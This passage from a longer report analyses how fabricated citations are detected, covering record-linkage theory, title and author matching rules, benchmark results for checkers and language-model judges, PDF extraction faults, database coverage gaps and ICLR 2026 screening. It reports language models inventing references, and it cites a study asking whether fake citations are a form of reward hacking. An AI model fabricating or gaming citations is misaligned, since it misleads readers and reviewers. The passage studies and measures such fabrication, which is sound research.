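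The figure for titles overstates imitation. The program chose the closest record by a total score in which the title counts for 60%, so it favoured records with similar titles. A manual analysis by Mohammad Samar Ansari, which Neralla and colleagues cite, also classed 27 of the 100 references as partial corruptions of real ones, and a matching title in one of these may be the title of the cited work. However, GPTZero's program selected the references for manual checking, so the set lacks any imitations good enough to pass it.

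The usual u-probabilities look far too low for fabricated references. If a fabricated reference shares a surname with its closest record 8% of the time, agreement on the surname is worth 3.6 bits instead of 9.9. With an agreement rate of 12 in 82 for the year, agreement on the year is worth 2.6 bits instead of 4.2. If one fabricated reference in ten carried the title of an existing paper, agreement on the title would be worth 3.3 bits instead of 16.6.

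An evaluator can adapt the theory by comparing each item only with its closest record and estimating u from items known to be fabricated. If the registry is complete and the search reliable, the prior odds of a match are (1 − f)/f, where f is the fabricated share. These odds are about +10 bits for published papers in which one reference in 1,000 is fabricated, and zero bits for a list that is half fabricated. The same garbled reference is therefore much more likely to be real in a published paper than in a model's list, as Xu and colleagues found when they checked CiteVerifier's flags.

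Comparing titles more strictly also helps. İlter accepts a match only if every substantive word in the cited title has a close counterpart in the record's title. This rules out a nearly identical title that differs in one key term, which might pass if the test only counted changed characters.

Newer statistical models can have the same weakness. Dasylva and colleagues avoid assuming conditional independence by counting each record's "neighbours", the records in the other file that closely resemble it. Their model assumes that everyone in the population appears in both files and that a neighbour is either the record's true match or an accidental look-alike. When an invented reference is based on one real paper, that paper is a neighbour of neither kind, and the model would tend to treat it as a match.

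### One record for each item

Fellegi and Sunter's rule classifies each pair separately, so it can link two items to the same record. If neither the list nor the registry contains duplicates, at most one of those links can be right. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, therefore estimates all the links together as a bipartite matching, which links each item to at most one record and each record to at most one item.

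This one-to-one constraint can expose a chimeric reference. Suppose the list with İlter's altered Self-Refine reference also cited the real paper correctly. The correct citation would have the higher weight, so it would be linked to the paper's record. The chimeric reference would then have to be linked to some other record or remain unlinked.

Jaro enforces the constraint by choosing the set of links with the highest total weight, then applying the thresholds to those links. Suppose item A scores 20 bits with record 1 and 18 with record 2, while item B scores 19 with record 1 and 2 with record 2. Taking the best pair first links A to record 1 and leaves B with record 2, for a total of 22. Linking A to record 2 and B to record 1 gives 37. Sadinle proves that the set with the highest total is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the comparison vectors are independent given the true matching.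 Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues (2017) explain in *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* that the vectors often aren't quite independent, because comparing A with records 1 and 2, and B with record 1, often already shows how B compares with record 2.

For citations, the constraint works only within a single reference list, because many papers can correctly cite the same work. It exposes a chimeric reference only if the list also cites the work that the reference imitates. It can also fail if the registry holds a preprint and its published version as separate records, since the correct citation can be matched to one and the chimeric reference to the other.

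An item can also remain unlinked because it has too many plausible matches. In one of Sadinle's examples, a record for "John Doe", born in 1990, could belong to any of three John Does in the other file. If the three are equally likely, none has a probability above one half, and one of Sadinle's estimators leaves the record unlinked even if it certainly belongs to one of them. Counting fabricated items requires the probability that an item has no match at all, which could be close to zero here.

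### Lists with few matches

Fabricated items have no records of their own, so a list with many of them overlaps little with any registry. Sadinle tested how overlap affects linkage using simulated pairs of files, with 500 people in each file described by first name, surname, age and occupation. The files shared 100%, 50% or 10% of their people, and each record had errors in one, two or three fields. The standard mixture model, combined with Jaro's one-to-one step, did very well at full overlap, but the share of its links that were correct fell as the overlap shrank, and at 10% overlap a large proportion were false.

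The mixture model always divides the pairs into two groups, even if the files have nobody in common. At low overlap it separated the pairs that disagreed most strongly from all the others, many of which were non-matches. Sadinle cites a rule of thumb from the US Census Bureau that more than 5% of the pairs should be matches. But the model did well on the simulated files at full overlap, where only 500 of the 250,000 pairs (0.2%) were matches, so the 5% rule is not a strict requirement.

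Sending doubtful pairs to clerical review did little to improve the links at 10% overlap, although Sadinle set μ, the allowed rate of false links among non-matching pairs, at only 0.0025. With about 250,000 non-matching pairs, that rate would allow some 625 false links, when there are only 50 true matches. The one-to-one step limits the total to 500 links, which is still far too many.

Sadinle's alternative, beta record linkage, enforces the one-to-one constraint and estimates the amount of overlap from the data. It requires stronger evidence when matches are scarce. In files of 500 records, a single candidate needs a likelihood ratio m/u of about 5.5 to be more probable than no match if 450 of the other records already have partners, and about 4,000 if only 50 do. This method was much more robust at low overlap, and its links were nearly all correct when it could leave uncertain cases undecided.

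Reference lists in published papers usually overlap heavily with the registries, apart from works that the registries don't cover. Models' lists can overlap very little, as Xu and colleagues found for UI-TARS. If a matcher uses the standard mixture model to estimate m and u from such a list, its false-link rate b will tend to rise with the fabricated share f. The flagged share will then understate fabrication most for the least reliable models. A fixed threshold, like CiteVerifier's 0.9, avoids this particular problem.

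The effect is probably weaker for citations than in Sadinle's simulation, because a title identifies a work much better than an age or occupation identifies a person. But the simulated people were drawn at random from Australian population data, so none of the non-matches were imitations of other records. Such imitations would produce additional false links.

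## How well do the matching rules in use work?

Most citation checkers apply a fixed rule instead of estimating m- and u-probabilities. The rule may look up an identifier, compare titles or authors, or combine several fields. Some checkers leave the decision to a language model.

### Identifier lookup

The simplest rule rejects a reference only if its DOI does not resolve. It missed most of the hallucinated entries in Kim and colleagues' test because it accepts any reference that has no DOI or that carries another work's DOI. Flagging every entry without a DOI would push the false-alarm rate above 50%, because only 46% of the valid entries in the benchmark have one.

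A stricter rule also compares the reference with the record behind the identifier. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes a reference to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" by Chen Zhu and others. Its arXiv identifier leads to a different paper, comparing traditional search engines with search based on language models. Comparing the two titles reveals the mismatch, which a rule that only checks whether the identifier exists would miss.

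### Title similarity and the 0.9 threshold

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) puts both titles in lower case, removes punctuation and computes the usual similarity, one minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the longer title's length. Including the name AugMix, the wrong title for that paper, "A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", has 77 characters, and the correct one, "A simple data processing method to improve robustness and uncertainty", has 76. Inserting "data processing" and deleting "under data shift" to correct the title takes 33 edits, counting spaces. The similarity is 1 − 33/77 = 0.57, so a threshold of 0.9 flags the reference although the paper exists. If a model instead invented a title that differed from the correct one only by having "measure" in place of "improve", the distance would be six edits and the similarity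 1 − 6/76 = 0.92, so the invented title would pass.

Xu and colleagues set CiteVerifier's threshold at 0.9 because it allows a difference of roughly one or two words in a long title. They then found that only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of model-generated citations.

CiteVerifier flagged 50.3% of the models' citations, which include both real and fabricated works. That share doesn't show that the threshold separates the real works from the fabricated ones. The check by hand is better evidence for the threshold, because it confirmed nearly all the sampled verdicts on the models' lists.

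For published papers, the researchers checked 400 accepted references and found none invalid. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75% (at 95% confidence), or some 16,000 invalid references among 2.2 million. The audit confirmed 739, so the sample is too small to rule out that the threshold misses most of the invalid references in published papers.

Moving the threshold would affect the two collections differently. Scores in published papers cluster close to 1, and most of the few lower scores come from scanning errors, hyphenation and typos. Raising the threshold towards 1 would therefore mainly flag real works. The models' scores are spread more evenly, so raising or lowering the threshold would change the flagged share steadily.

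Suppose a stricter threshold raised the missed-link rate by 0.2 percentage points and lowered the false-link rate by 5 points. Among the 2.2 million published references, it would wrongly flag about 4,400 more references to real works and catch about 37 more invalid ones, if 739 is the true total of invalid references. Among the models' 332,000 citations, about half of them fabricated, it would wrongly flag about 330 more and catch about 8,300 more fabrications. A more lenient threshold would save people who check published papers a lot of work, but a test of models would miss many more fabrications.

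### Comparing authors

References with a real title and false authors are common, and they pass any title rule. Tong and colleagues examined 423 hallucinated citations from real manuscripts and could trace 252 of them to a specific real work. In 185 of those 252 (73%), only the authors were wrong. A title rule would therefore miss at least 44% of all 423.

*Is This the Real Life?* presents Hallucinator, a program that requires both the title and the set of authors to match. Stringhini and Blackburn ran it on 50 of the NeurIPS 2025 papers in which GPTZero had found hallucinated citations. Of 2,649 references, Hallucinator flagged 103 as non-existent and 69 as having the wrong authors. They checked these 172 flags by hand and found that 107 were correct.

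The author comparison caused 23 of the 65 wrong flags, and parsing faults and gaps in the databases caused the rest. Some references to a chapter named the book's editor instead of the chapter's authors. Others named a company where the database listed individuals, as with the technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek. In eight cases a database returned a record with no authors, which the program treated as a mismatch.

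By the time of this test, authors had corrected 26 of the 100 citations on GPTZero's list in the published versions. Hallucinator flagged 71 of the remaining 74 and found 36 that GPTZero had not listed. The list is therefore incomplete even for the papers it covers, which matters because several other studies use it as a test set.

### Combining the fields

The program that Neralla and colleagues tested scores each reference on the similarity of its title (60%), authors (25%) and venue (15%), and labels it "verified" if the total reaches 80 out of 100. If the program can't read the authors or the venue, it uses the title's score instead. A missing field therefore counts in the reference's favour whenever the title matches well, whereas in Fellegi and Sunter's theory it would not affect the score.

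Two of the six fabricated references that the program passed had a perfect title score, one matching surname out of three and no readable venue. With full marks for the venue, each scored 0.6 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3. Dropping the venue and rescaling the other two weights would give 80.4, still a pass. If the title and the authors counted equally, the total would be 66.7, which the program labels "partial". Neralla and colleagues conclude that the program is wrong to give the title the most weight, because false authors reveal most fabrications while titles often look convincing.

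*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a reference counts as fake if its title, authors, venue, year or identifier is inconsistent with the evidence. This rule catches small errors, but false alarms add up across the five comparisons. If each comparison wrongly failed for 1% of sound references, independently of the others, the rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of them. To limit false alarms, *CiteAudit* allows for different forms of a name and for differences in year and venue between a preprint and its published version.

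Li and colleagues' CiteTracer records whether each field in a reference matches, conflicts or is missing. If every field matches a single record, it accepts the reference immediately. Otherwise a language model interprets the differences, and a second model, with instructions for real, doubtful or hallucinated references, gives the verdict. CiteTracer assigned the correct code to 97.1% of 2,450 synthetic citations and caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference submissions. Neither the second set nor the one Neralla and colleagues used contains any sound references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

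### Five tools on the same references

Badalova and Mayr's test includes 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones. The error rates in this table are calculated by counting the sound references as real and the problematic ones as fabricated.

| Tool | Flagged | Correct flags | Missed-link rate | False-link rate | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 38 | 18 | 28% | 45% | +5 |
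| Hallucinator | 57 | 29 | 39% | 12% | +24 |
| CheckIfExist | 65 | 31 | 48% | 6% | +32 |
| RefChecker | 68 | 32 | 51% | 3% | +35 |
| HalRef | 77 | 24 | 75% | 27% | +44 |

HalluCiteChecker's count of problematic references came closest to the true number, but only because it wrongly flagged about as many sound references as it missed problematic ones. RefChecker found all but one of the problematic references, but it flagged more than twice as many references as were problematic. Hallucinator gave the most correct verdicts, 72 out of 104, and was the only tool to beat the 71 that a program would get right by flagging nothing.

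The sample is too small for precise rates. HalluCiteChecker missed 15 of the 33 problematic references, which is compatible with a false-link rate of about 30% to 62%. RefChecker missed one, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 15%. The references come from only three documents, and one of them contains 26 of the 33 problematic references, so an unusual citation style in that document could distort all the results.

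The label "problematic" covers wrong DOIs, venues and publication status as well as works that nobody could find. HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so it accepts a real paper listed with a wrong DOI. The test counts this as a miss, although linking the reference to a record was correct under a narrower definition.

Error rates can also differ greatly between tests of the same program. Hallucinator wrongly flagged 39% of the sound references here, but about 2.6% in Stringhini and Blackburn's test. Their program had been tuned on computer science papers, and they knew well how it fails when they cleared its flags. An evaluator who used the published 2.6% in the formula for the flagged share could be wrong by a factor of fifteen.

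### Language models as judges

Xu and colleagues asked their thirteen models to judge 100 references from the audit of published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid. On average, the models judged about 38 correctly, fewer than the 50 expected from guessing. They accepted about 16 of the 50 valid references and recognised about 23 of the 50 invalid ones. (Xu and colleagues call the second figure "invalid precision", but it is recall, because it is a share of all the invalid references, not of the references the models flagged as invalid.) Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, with 56 correct. It recognised all 50 invalid references but accepted only 6 of the valid ones.

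If we count every valid reference the models failed to accept as flagged, the models flagged 69% of valid references and only 45% of invalid ones. The flagged share would then fall as fabrication rose, from 69% for a list with no fabricated items to 45% for a list with only fabricated items, so using it to count fabrications would be misleading.

It is unclear why the models did worse than chance. Unreadable answers may have counted as errors. Xu and colleagues turned on web search through a third-party service and caution that this may not have activated the vendors' own search tools.

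Newer models do much better. In September 2026, Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, without looking anything up, caught 90.6% of hallucinated entries and wrongly flagged 15.4% of valid ones. The valid entries came mostly from well-known machine-learning conferences of 2021–2023, so the model may have memorized many of them during training. The hardest entries for almost every model were those with another paper's authors or a title one or two words different from a real one.

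A judge's error rates are also unstable. When Kim and colleagues first ran the test in May, the same model wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the valid entries. In a separate experiment with four models, rewording the instructions changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly affected the models' ranking.

Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more hallucinated references, but it also flagged more real ones. When Kim and colleagues allowed it up to five lookups per reference, the share of hallucinated references it caught rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging only references that are missing from every source or that a record contradicts.

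Kim and colleagues also tried a two-stage design, in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and a model with lookups judges the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, it caught 99.0% of hallucinated entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid ones. They treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

### Why small errors are harder

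CiteCheck, a program by Khajavi and colleagues, searches several databases and the web for the closest real paper. In a separate step, a language model scores the agreement between the citation and that paper from 0 to 10. Citations scoring 7.25 or more count as exact, those below 1.25 as major hallucinations, and those in between as minor ones. The researchers chose these thresholds using 190 citations and tested the program on another 792.

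The test of CiteCheck started with 982 real physics citations. The model GPT-4o-mini corrupted details in 300 of them (minor hallucinations) and turned 326 into papers that don't exist (major hallucinations). The other 356 were left unchanged. CiteCheck's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 98.3 for major hallucinations, 81.7 for minor ones and 86.1 for unchanged citations. The best model without CiteCheck's pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, scored 94.3 on major hallucinations and 76.6 on minor ones.

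A search for an invented paper usually finds no close record, or one that differs in nearly every field, so the judge has plenty of evidence. When a real citation has a minor corruption, the search finds the right paper and the judge has to decide whether a small difference is an error. In one example, "Virey, 2009" became "Virey, J. 2008" with a different web address. An added initial is normally harmless, and a year that is off by one could be the date of a preprint.

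Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. The instructions for minor corruptions allowed GPT-4o-mini to add or remove a middle initial, which Li and colleagues would class as a difference of form in a real citation. The major hallucinations were easy to detect because the instructions asked for an invented title with at least one made-up name, and for changes to several other fields. One such title was "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method". CiteCheck would probably score below 98.3 on fabrications that stay close to one real paper.

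### Synthetic and real-world tests

Shi and colleagues tested their own system, also called CiteAudit, and several others on two sets of references. The generated set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 with errors that the researchers introduced. The real-world set has 2,889 sound references and 467 hallucinated ones from manuscripts and other scholarly records.

| Checker | Sound references flagged, generated set | Fakes missed, generated set | Sound references flagged, real-world set | Fakes missed, real-world set |
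|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 8.6% | 47.7% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 1.0% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 27.6% | 47.0% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 24.8% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| CiteAudit | 3.8% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.2 labelled none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set as fake, but it mislabelled 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. Its count of fakes was 9% too low in the generated set and 3.7 times too high in the real-world set. One likely reason is that the generated set starts from clean official entries, whereas references in manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted.

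GPTZero's program caught 72.4% of the fakes in both the generated set and the real one, so Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set represents real errors well. But the program's false-alarm rate on sound references was 17% in one set and 47% in the other, so the generated set is a poor guide to how often a checker wrongly flags sound references.

In October 2026, Tong and colleagues tested their system, CiteAnchor, on the same 3,356 real-world references. CiteAnchor first classifies each reference as a paper, a book or a web page, and searches accordingly. For each field, it distinguishes contradictions from missing information. It then determines separately whether the reference is wrong and which real work, if any, the reference describes.

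One reference in the set cites ATOM3D, a real paper about learning from molecular structures, but seven of the ten authors it lists are not among the paper's thirteen. CiteAnchor flagged the reference and identified the paper. Tong and colleagues compared CiteAnchor with three other methods, which all accepted the reference, and two of them reported that the author list matched.

CiteAnchor reached an F1 of 0.841 with GPT-5.6 Luna, almost the same as the 0.838 that Shi and colleagues had reported for CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash. But the errors behind the two scores are very different, and so are the resulting counts.

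| System and model | F1 | Wrong flags | Missed fakes | Total flagged (467 true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.838 | 149 | 23 | 593 |
| CiteAudit, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.762 | 120 | 106 | 481 |
| CiteAnchor, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.841 | 54 | 89 | 432 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna without search | 0.374 | 54 | 347 | 174 |

CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna has a lower F1 than the two leading combinations, but its total is the closest to the true one, again because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. An evaluator who wants a count therefore needs both error rates, which can't be worked out from F1 alone.

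Searching raised the number of fakes that GPT-5.6 Luna caught from 120 to 378 without adding any wrong flags. How the system uses the evidence also matters. When Tong and colleagues gave the model the same records but asked for a single overall judgement, F1 fell from 0.841 to 0.643.

CiteAnchor's missed-link rate of 1.9% is still high for published papers. In the test set, where 14% of references were fabricated, 87.5% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, only about 4% of its flags would be right in a collection with one fabricated reference in 1,000.

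### Leaving cases undecided

A matching rule can also leave some citations undecided. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)*, a study of how training affects citations, checked 40,840 model-written citations against five databases and classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. For example, it classed court cases missing from the legal database CourtListener as unverifiable, because the database may not include every real case.

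This reduces wrong accusations, but even if every definite verdict is correct, the fabricated share could be anywhere from 42.9% to 78.3%.

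## How do extraction faults and incomplete databases make real works look fabricated?

A program can fail to match a reference to a real work because it misreads the reference or because its databases lack the work. The best-documented case is an audit that its author later corrected. In January, İlter (2026) reported in *The 17% Gap* that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced to any work. In November, İlter withdrew that figure in a second version of the paper, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, which reported 13 fabricated references among 9,012 checkable ones, or 0.14%.

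### How the first version reached 17.0%

İlter's first program extracted 5,514 citations from the text of the PDFs. It labelled a citation "valid" if its DOI or arXiv identifier led to a page. It searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the titles of the others and scored the closest result by Levenshtein similarity. It labelled a citation "valid" if the score was 85% or more, "sloppy" if it was between 50% and 85%, and "phantom" if it was below 50% or if the citation's DOI returned an error. It labelled badly garbled text "unknown" and set it aside.

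This produced 939 phantoms, a rate of 17.0%. İlter attributed 737 of them to damaged PDF text even in the first version, but kept them in the headline rate. Leaving them out of the phantom count would have lowered the rate to 3.7%. İlter also argued that 17.0% was probably too low, because some of the 1,780 unknown citations might not exist either. Assuming that 30% of them didn't exist, İlter calculated an adjusted rate of 26.7%.

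The second version traces the errors to several faults in the program. One was the pattern for recognising DOIs, which accepted any run of letters, digits, dots, colons and slashes after the prefix. PDF extraction often removes the space after a DOI, so the pattern also captured the text that followed. In one reference, the word "URL" and a web address came directly after the DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340. The program looked up the whole string, and when the lookup failed, it recorded a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 phantoms with supposedly broken DOIs, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI, 33 had a truncated DOI such as "10.48550/ar", and five had what looked like a complete arXiv DOI.

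Some titles also lost spaces. The program set aside any string in which spaces made up less than 10% of the characters, compared with 15–18% in ordinary English, but strings that had lost fewer spaces still went on to the title search. Missing spaces alone do little to the similarity score. The correct AugMix title has 76 characters, and removing all ten of its spaces would still leave a similarity of 0.87. Missing spaces probably affect the search more, because a database may return a different paper when several words in the query are run together.

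The program also extracted pieces of tables, captions and broken lines as references. When İlter compared the extracted citations with the papers' source files, 920 of the 5,514 matched no entry in any bibliography.

Finally, the program extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contain 3,079 references, about a third of the total, and three of them contain nine of the 13 fabricated references. The program therefore missed most of the actual fabrications, whereas the other faults inflated the count. The per-paper statistics also gave these 16 papers a phantom rate of zero, as if the program had checked their references and found no phantoms.

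### What the 939 phantoms were

İlter traced every citation from the first version to the new audit. In the following table, "other outcomes" covers real works with faulty details, partial title matches, web pages and software, failed lookups, and references that needed a manual check.

| Class in the first version | Citations | Verified as the cited work | Other outcomes | Not in the source bibliography |
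|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2,259 | 1,990 | 116 | 153 |
| Sloppy | 536 | 453 | 34 | 49 |
| Unknown | 1,780 | 1,172 | 98 | 510 |
| Phantom: damaged text | 737 | 518 | 53 | 166 |
| Phantom: broken DOI | 154 | 121 | 13 | 20 |
| Phantom: no similar title | 48 | 13 | 13 | 22 |

The new program verified 652 of the 939 phantoms as the cited work. Another 208 had no counterpart in the source bibliographies, and 42 were real works with a metadata error, web pages and similar sources, or references whose lookup had failed. İlter reviewed the remaining 37 by hand. None of the 939 turned out to be fabricated, including the 48 that the first version had labelled pure hallucinations.

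The first program's flags therefore had a precision of zero. Their recall was also zero, because none of the 5,514 extracted citations corresponded to any of the 13 fabricated references. Of the 4,594 citations that corresponded to an entry in a source bibliography, the program flagged 731, a missed-link rate of about 16%.

İlter has also withdrawn other claims that the 17.0% figure had supported. One was a projection that the share of sound citations would halve in about 3.7 generations of survey papers. Another was that the phantom rate had reached an equilibrium over 16 months, although the papers' submission dates span only about four and a half months.

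### "Not found" and "not checked"

The second version takes references from the LaTeX typesetting files that authors upload to arXiv. These files list each reference as a separate entry, so the program doesn't have to reconstruct the list from a printed page.

For a reference with a DOI, the program checks whether the DOI is registered and compares the registered title with the cited one. For a reference with an arXiv identifier, it compares the cited title with both the first and latest titles of the preprint, because authors sometimes rename their preprints. If these checks don't verify the reference, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex by title. A title similarity score of 85% or more at any stage verifies the work, but the program records a metadata error if an identifier failed or led to a different work.

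The program then sorts the references it couldn't verify. It first separates those whose DOI belongs to another work, then web pages, software and datasets, and then partial title matches. It labels each remaining reference "not checked" if any lookup failed, and "not found" only if every lookup worked and returned nothing similar.

Many programs don't make this distinction. If 0.14% of references are fabricated and queries fail for 1% of the real ones, such a program will report about eight times the true rate. Failed queries are common. Stringhini and Blackburn note that several databases limit how many queries Hallucinator can send, and OpenAlex was down on the day of one submission deadline. Hallucinator avoids some of these limits by searching downloaded copies of databases such as DBLP and storing earlier results.

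İlter had similar trouble during the re-audit. DBLP was unusable, and arXiv's title search stopped responding partway through a second round of checks, so the program searched only OpenAlex for the later references.

İlter judged 326 references by hand, with help from an AI model. For 280 of them, İlter did no individual search and relied on the record the program had already found and on general knowledge of the literature. Most of these were either references whose listed authors matched the record or web pages and similar sources. No second person checked the verdicts, and four references remained unresolved.

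These limits make the 0.14% rate uncertain, but not by enough to bring it back up to the original figure. If 5% of the 280 unsearched references were fabricated, the count would rise from 13 to 27. If all of them were, the rate would be about 3.3%. With only 13 fabrications in 9,012 references, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.08% to 0.25%, and the real range is wider because the fabrications cluster in a few papers. İlter also classed four of the 13 only as likely fabrications.

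The re-audit found 41 references to real works with faulty identifiers, more than the number of fabricated references. In 30 cases the identifier led to a different work. Two references had identifiers with the prefix 10.5555, which the publisher ACM displays as DOIs in its digital library but has never registered. An author who copies one correctly will therefore cite a DOI that leads nowhere, and a checker that treats a dead DOI as evidence of fabrication will wrongly flag the reference.

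A database can introduce a false author too. One paper credits "The promise and peril of generative AI", a 2023 feature in Nature, to "Jo, A.", although Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden wrote it. İlter suspects that software collecting the article's details picked up a damaged form of the credit for the illustrator, whose surname is Jońca. The reference looks like a model invented it, but a person could have imported it from a reference manager.

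### Errors in the databases' own records

Auditors can avoid PDF extraction by reading references from a paper's source files, but these aren't always available. Zhao and colleagues had LaTeX files for 60.9% of the arXiv papers in their audit and used GROBID to read the PDFs of the rest. When they checked unmatched references by hand, they found that most of the real works had failed to match because the title was badly parsed or the source wasn't academic.

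Errors in a publisher's data can also make correct references look wrong. ACM gave Denny and colleagues its complete metadata, which includes each paper's reference list as plain text. Their program flagged 1,278 references whose authors seemed not to match the cited ACM paper. They removed 450 of these because the program had linked a blog post, a news article or another publisher's work to an ACM paper with a similar title. Checking the PDFs showed that 229 of the remaining 828 were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in ACM's data, often because the data had lost the words "et al.". Errors in ACM's data were the most common explanation, slightly ahead of real errors in the author list.

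When Stringhini and Blackburn tested their program, Hallucinator, on NeurIPS papers, parsing faults caused 32 of the 65 wrong flags, and gaps in the databases caused 10. The parsing faults included mishandling words hyphenated at the end of a line and reading authors' or journal names as part of the title. The program already has rules for 20 reference styles, which the developers keep adjusting by comparing the PDFs of new arXiv papers with their source files. Gaps caused few errors here, probably because Hallucinator searches nine sources and computer science is unusually well indexed.

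### What the databases leave out

Coverage is much worse for some languages and fields. *Beyond openness* (2025) compares OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, a Chinese database. According to Wanfang, the journals in the comparison had published 6.45 million articles, and OpenAlex had records of about 1.55 million, or 24%. For articles on language and writing, the share was 11%. Coverage was generally better in the natural and life sciences than in the humanities and social sciences.

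Some of the missing articles were in OpenAlex. The researchers had searched by each journal's print serial number, and a further search by DOI found 192,108 articles that the first search had missed. A citation checker that searches by title can also miss a real work if the database has the title only in another language.

Countries other than China are also affected. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) finds that few of the papers OpenAlex lists from France and South Korea are in languages other than English, although both countries have national databases. It also finds that OpenAlex labels some non-English papers as English, so an evaluator who uses those labels to compare missed-link rates between languages will count some non-English papers in the English group.

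Reference checks give rougher figures for the coverage of Crossref and Semantic Scholar. In Crossref's own matching test, it had records of the cited works for about 60% of the reference strings. Denny and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for 904 references that appeared to cite computing education venues but matched no ACM record, and found no match for 239 of them. Only 30 of all the references they checked by hand were confirmed as fabricated, so at least 209 of those 239 were not.

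| Database | References or articles sought | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | Articles in Chinese journals | 24% |
| OpenAlex | Chinese articles on language and writing | 11% |
| OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar together | References in Zhao and colleagues' audit | 95.1% |
| Crossref | Crossref's 2,000 test strings | 60% |
| Semantic Scholar | Computing education references without an ACM match | 74% |

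These percentages can't be used to rank the databases, because the material differs so much. Denny and colleagues had already removed the references that were easiest to match, and their 74% also reflects badly parsed titles. Zhao and colleagues' 95.1% comes mostly from papers in science and medicine, which mainly cite other well-indexed papers. Each figure applies only to material like that in its row.

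Gaps in a database can also hide fabrications. According to the review *OpenAlex* (2025), OpenAlex drops a reference from a paper's record if the cited work isn't in its database. In a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, OpenAlex held 586 million references, while the commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus each held more than 720 million. A researcher who took reference lists from OpenAlex and then checked them against OpenAlex would find almost nothing missing, because OpenAlex would already have dropped any invented works, along with real books and reports it doesn't index.

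Theses, technical reports and workshop papers are often missing from all the large indexes. Stringhini and Blackburn also mention older papers that appear in Google Scholar only through other papers' reference lists, and law and social science publications from publishers that none of their sources cover. Databases may not have added very recent papers yet. A language model that checks references from memory has a similar problem with anything published after its training, which may be why GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged far more valid entries from 2024–2025 than from 2021–2023 in the HALLMARK test.

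### Whose references look fabricated?

Judging by the coverage figures, checkers will probably wrongly flag scholars who cite non-English work more often than others, and scholars in the humanities, law and social sciences more often than those in computer science. Suppose a linguist cites ten real Chinese articles on language and writing. If each has an 11% chance of being in OpenAlex, a checker that relies on OpenAlex alone will fail to find about nine of them. A machine-learning researcher who cites ten recent conference papers might have none wrongly flagged.

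Searching more databases helps only if they cover different material. HalluCiteChecker, one of the tools that Badalova and Mayr tested, searches the ACL Anthology (a collection of papers on language processing), arXiv and DBLP. It will flag most real articles in psychology or history, because none of the three databases is meant to include them. CheckIfExist searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which cover every field but have the gaps described above.

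Even careful manual checks can fail to settle whether a reference is real. For *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Nature's news team examined the 100 publications that software from the company Grounded AI had ranked as most suspicious out of more than 4,000. The team found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. In another 22, the suspicious references led to real publications, which the software had sometimes failed to recognise because of the references' formatting. The other 13 remained unclear. Some of these cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English, and the team could not establish whether the articles existed.

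The ranking should have put the clearest cases first, so a 22% error rate among the top 100 suggests that flags further down the list would be wrong more often. The unclear cases also show why "not found" shouldn't be treated as "fabricated", even after a person has searched. A Nature journalist may fail to find an article in a regional journal because they lack access to the library or database that has it.

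### What conferences learned in 2026

Conferences have begun to screen submissions for fabricated references, and a wrong flag can keep an author's paper from being published. The largest documented effort was at ICLR, an AI conference with 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 (about 1.3%) for checking by hand. The programme chairs said that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations.

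In their retrospective, the chairs at ICLR (2026) say that the automated system had "a significant false positive rate", partly because some authors had translated the titles of non-English papers into English. Area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, checked the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. The conference rejected a paper without completing the normal review (a desk rejection) only after at least three people had reviewed it. Authors could appeal, but the chairs don't say how many did or how many rejections were reversed.

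The chairs declined to tell Nature how many papers they rejected for fabricated references. The conference desk-rejected 779 papers for procedural and content violations combined, so at least about 220 of the roughly 1,000 flagged manuscripts were not desk-rejected. Those manuscripts either passed the checks or were withdrawn first.

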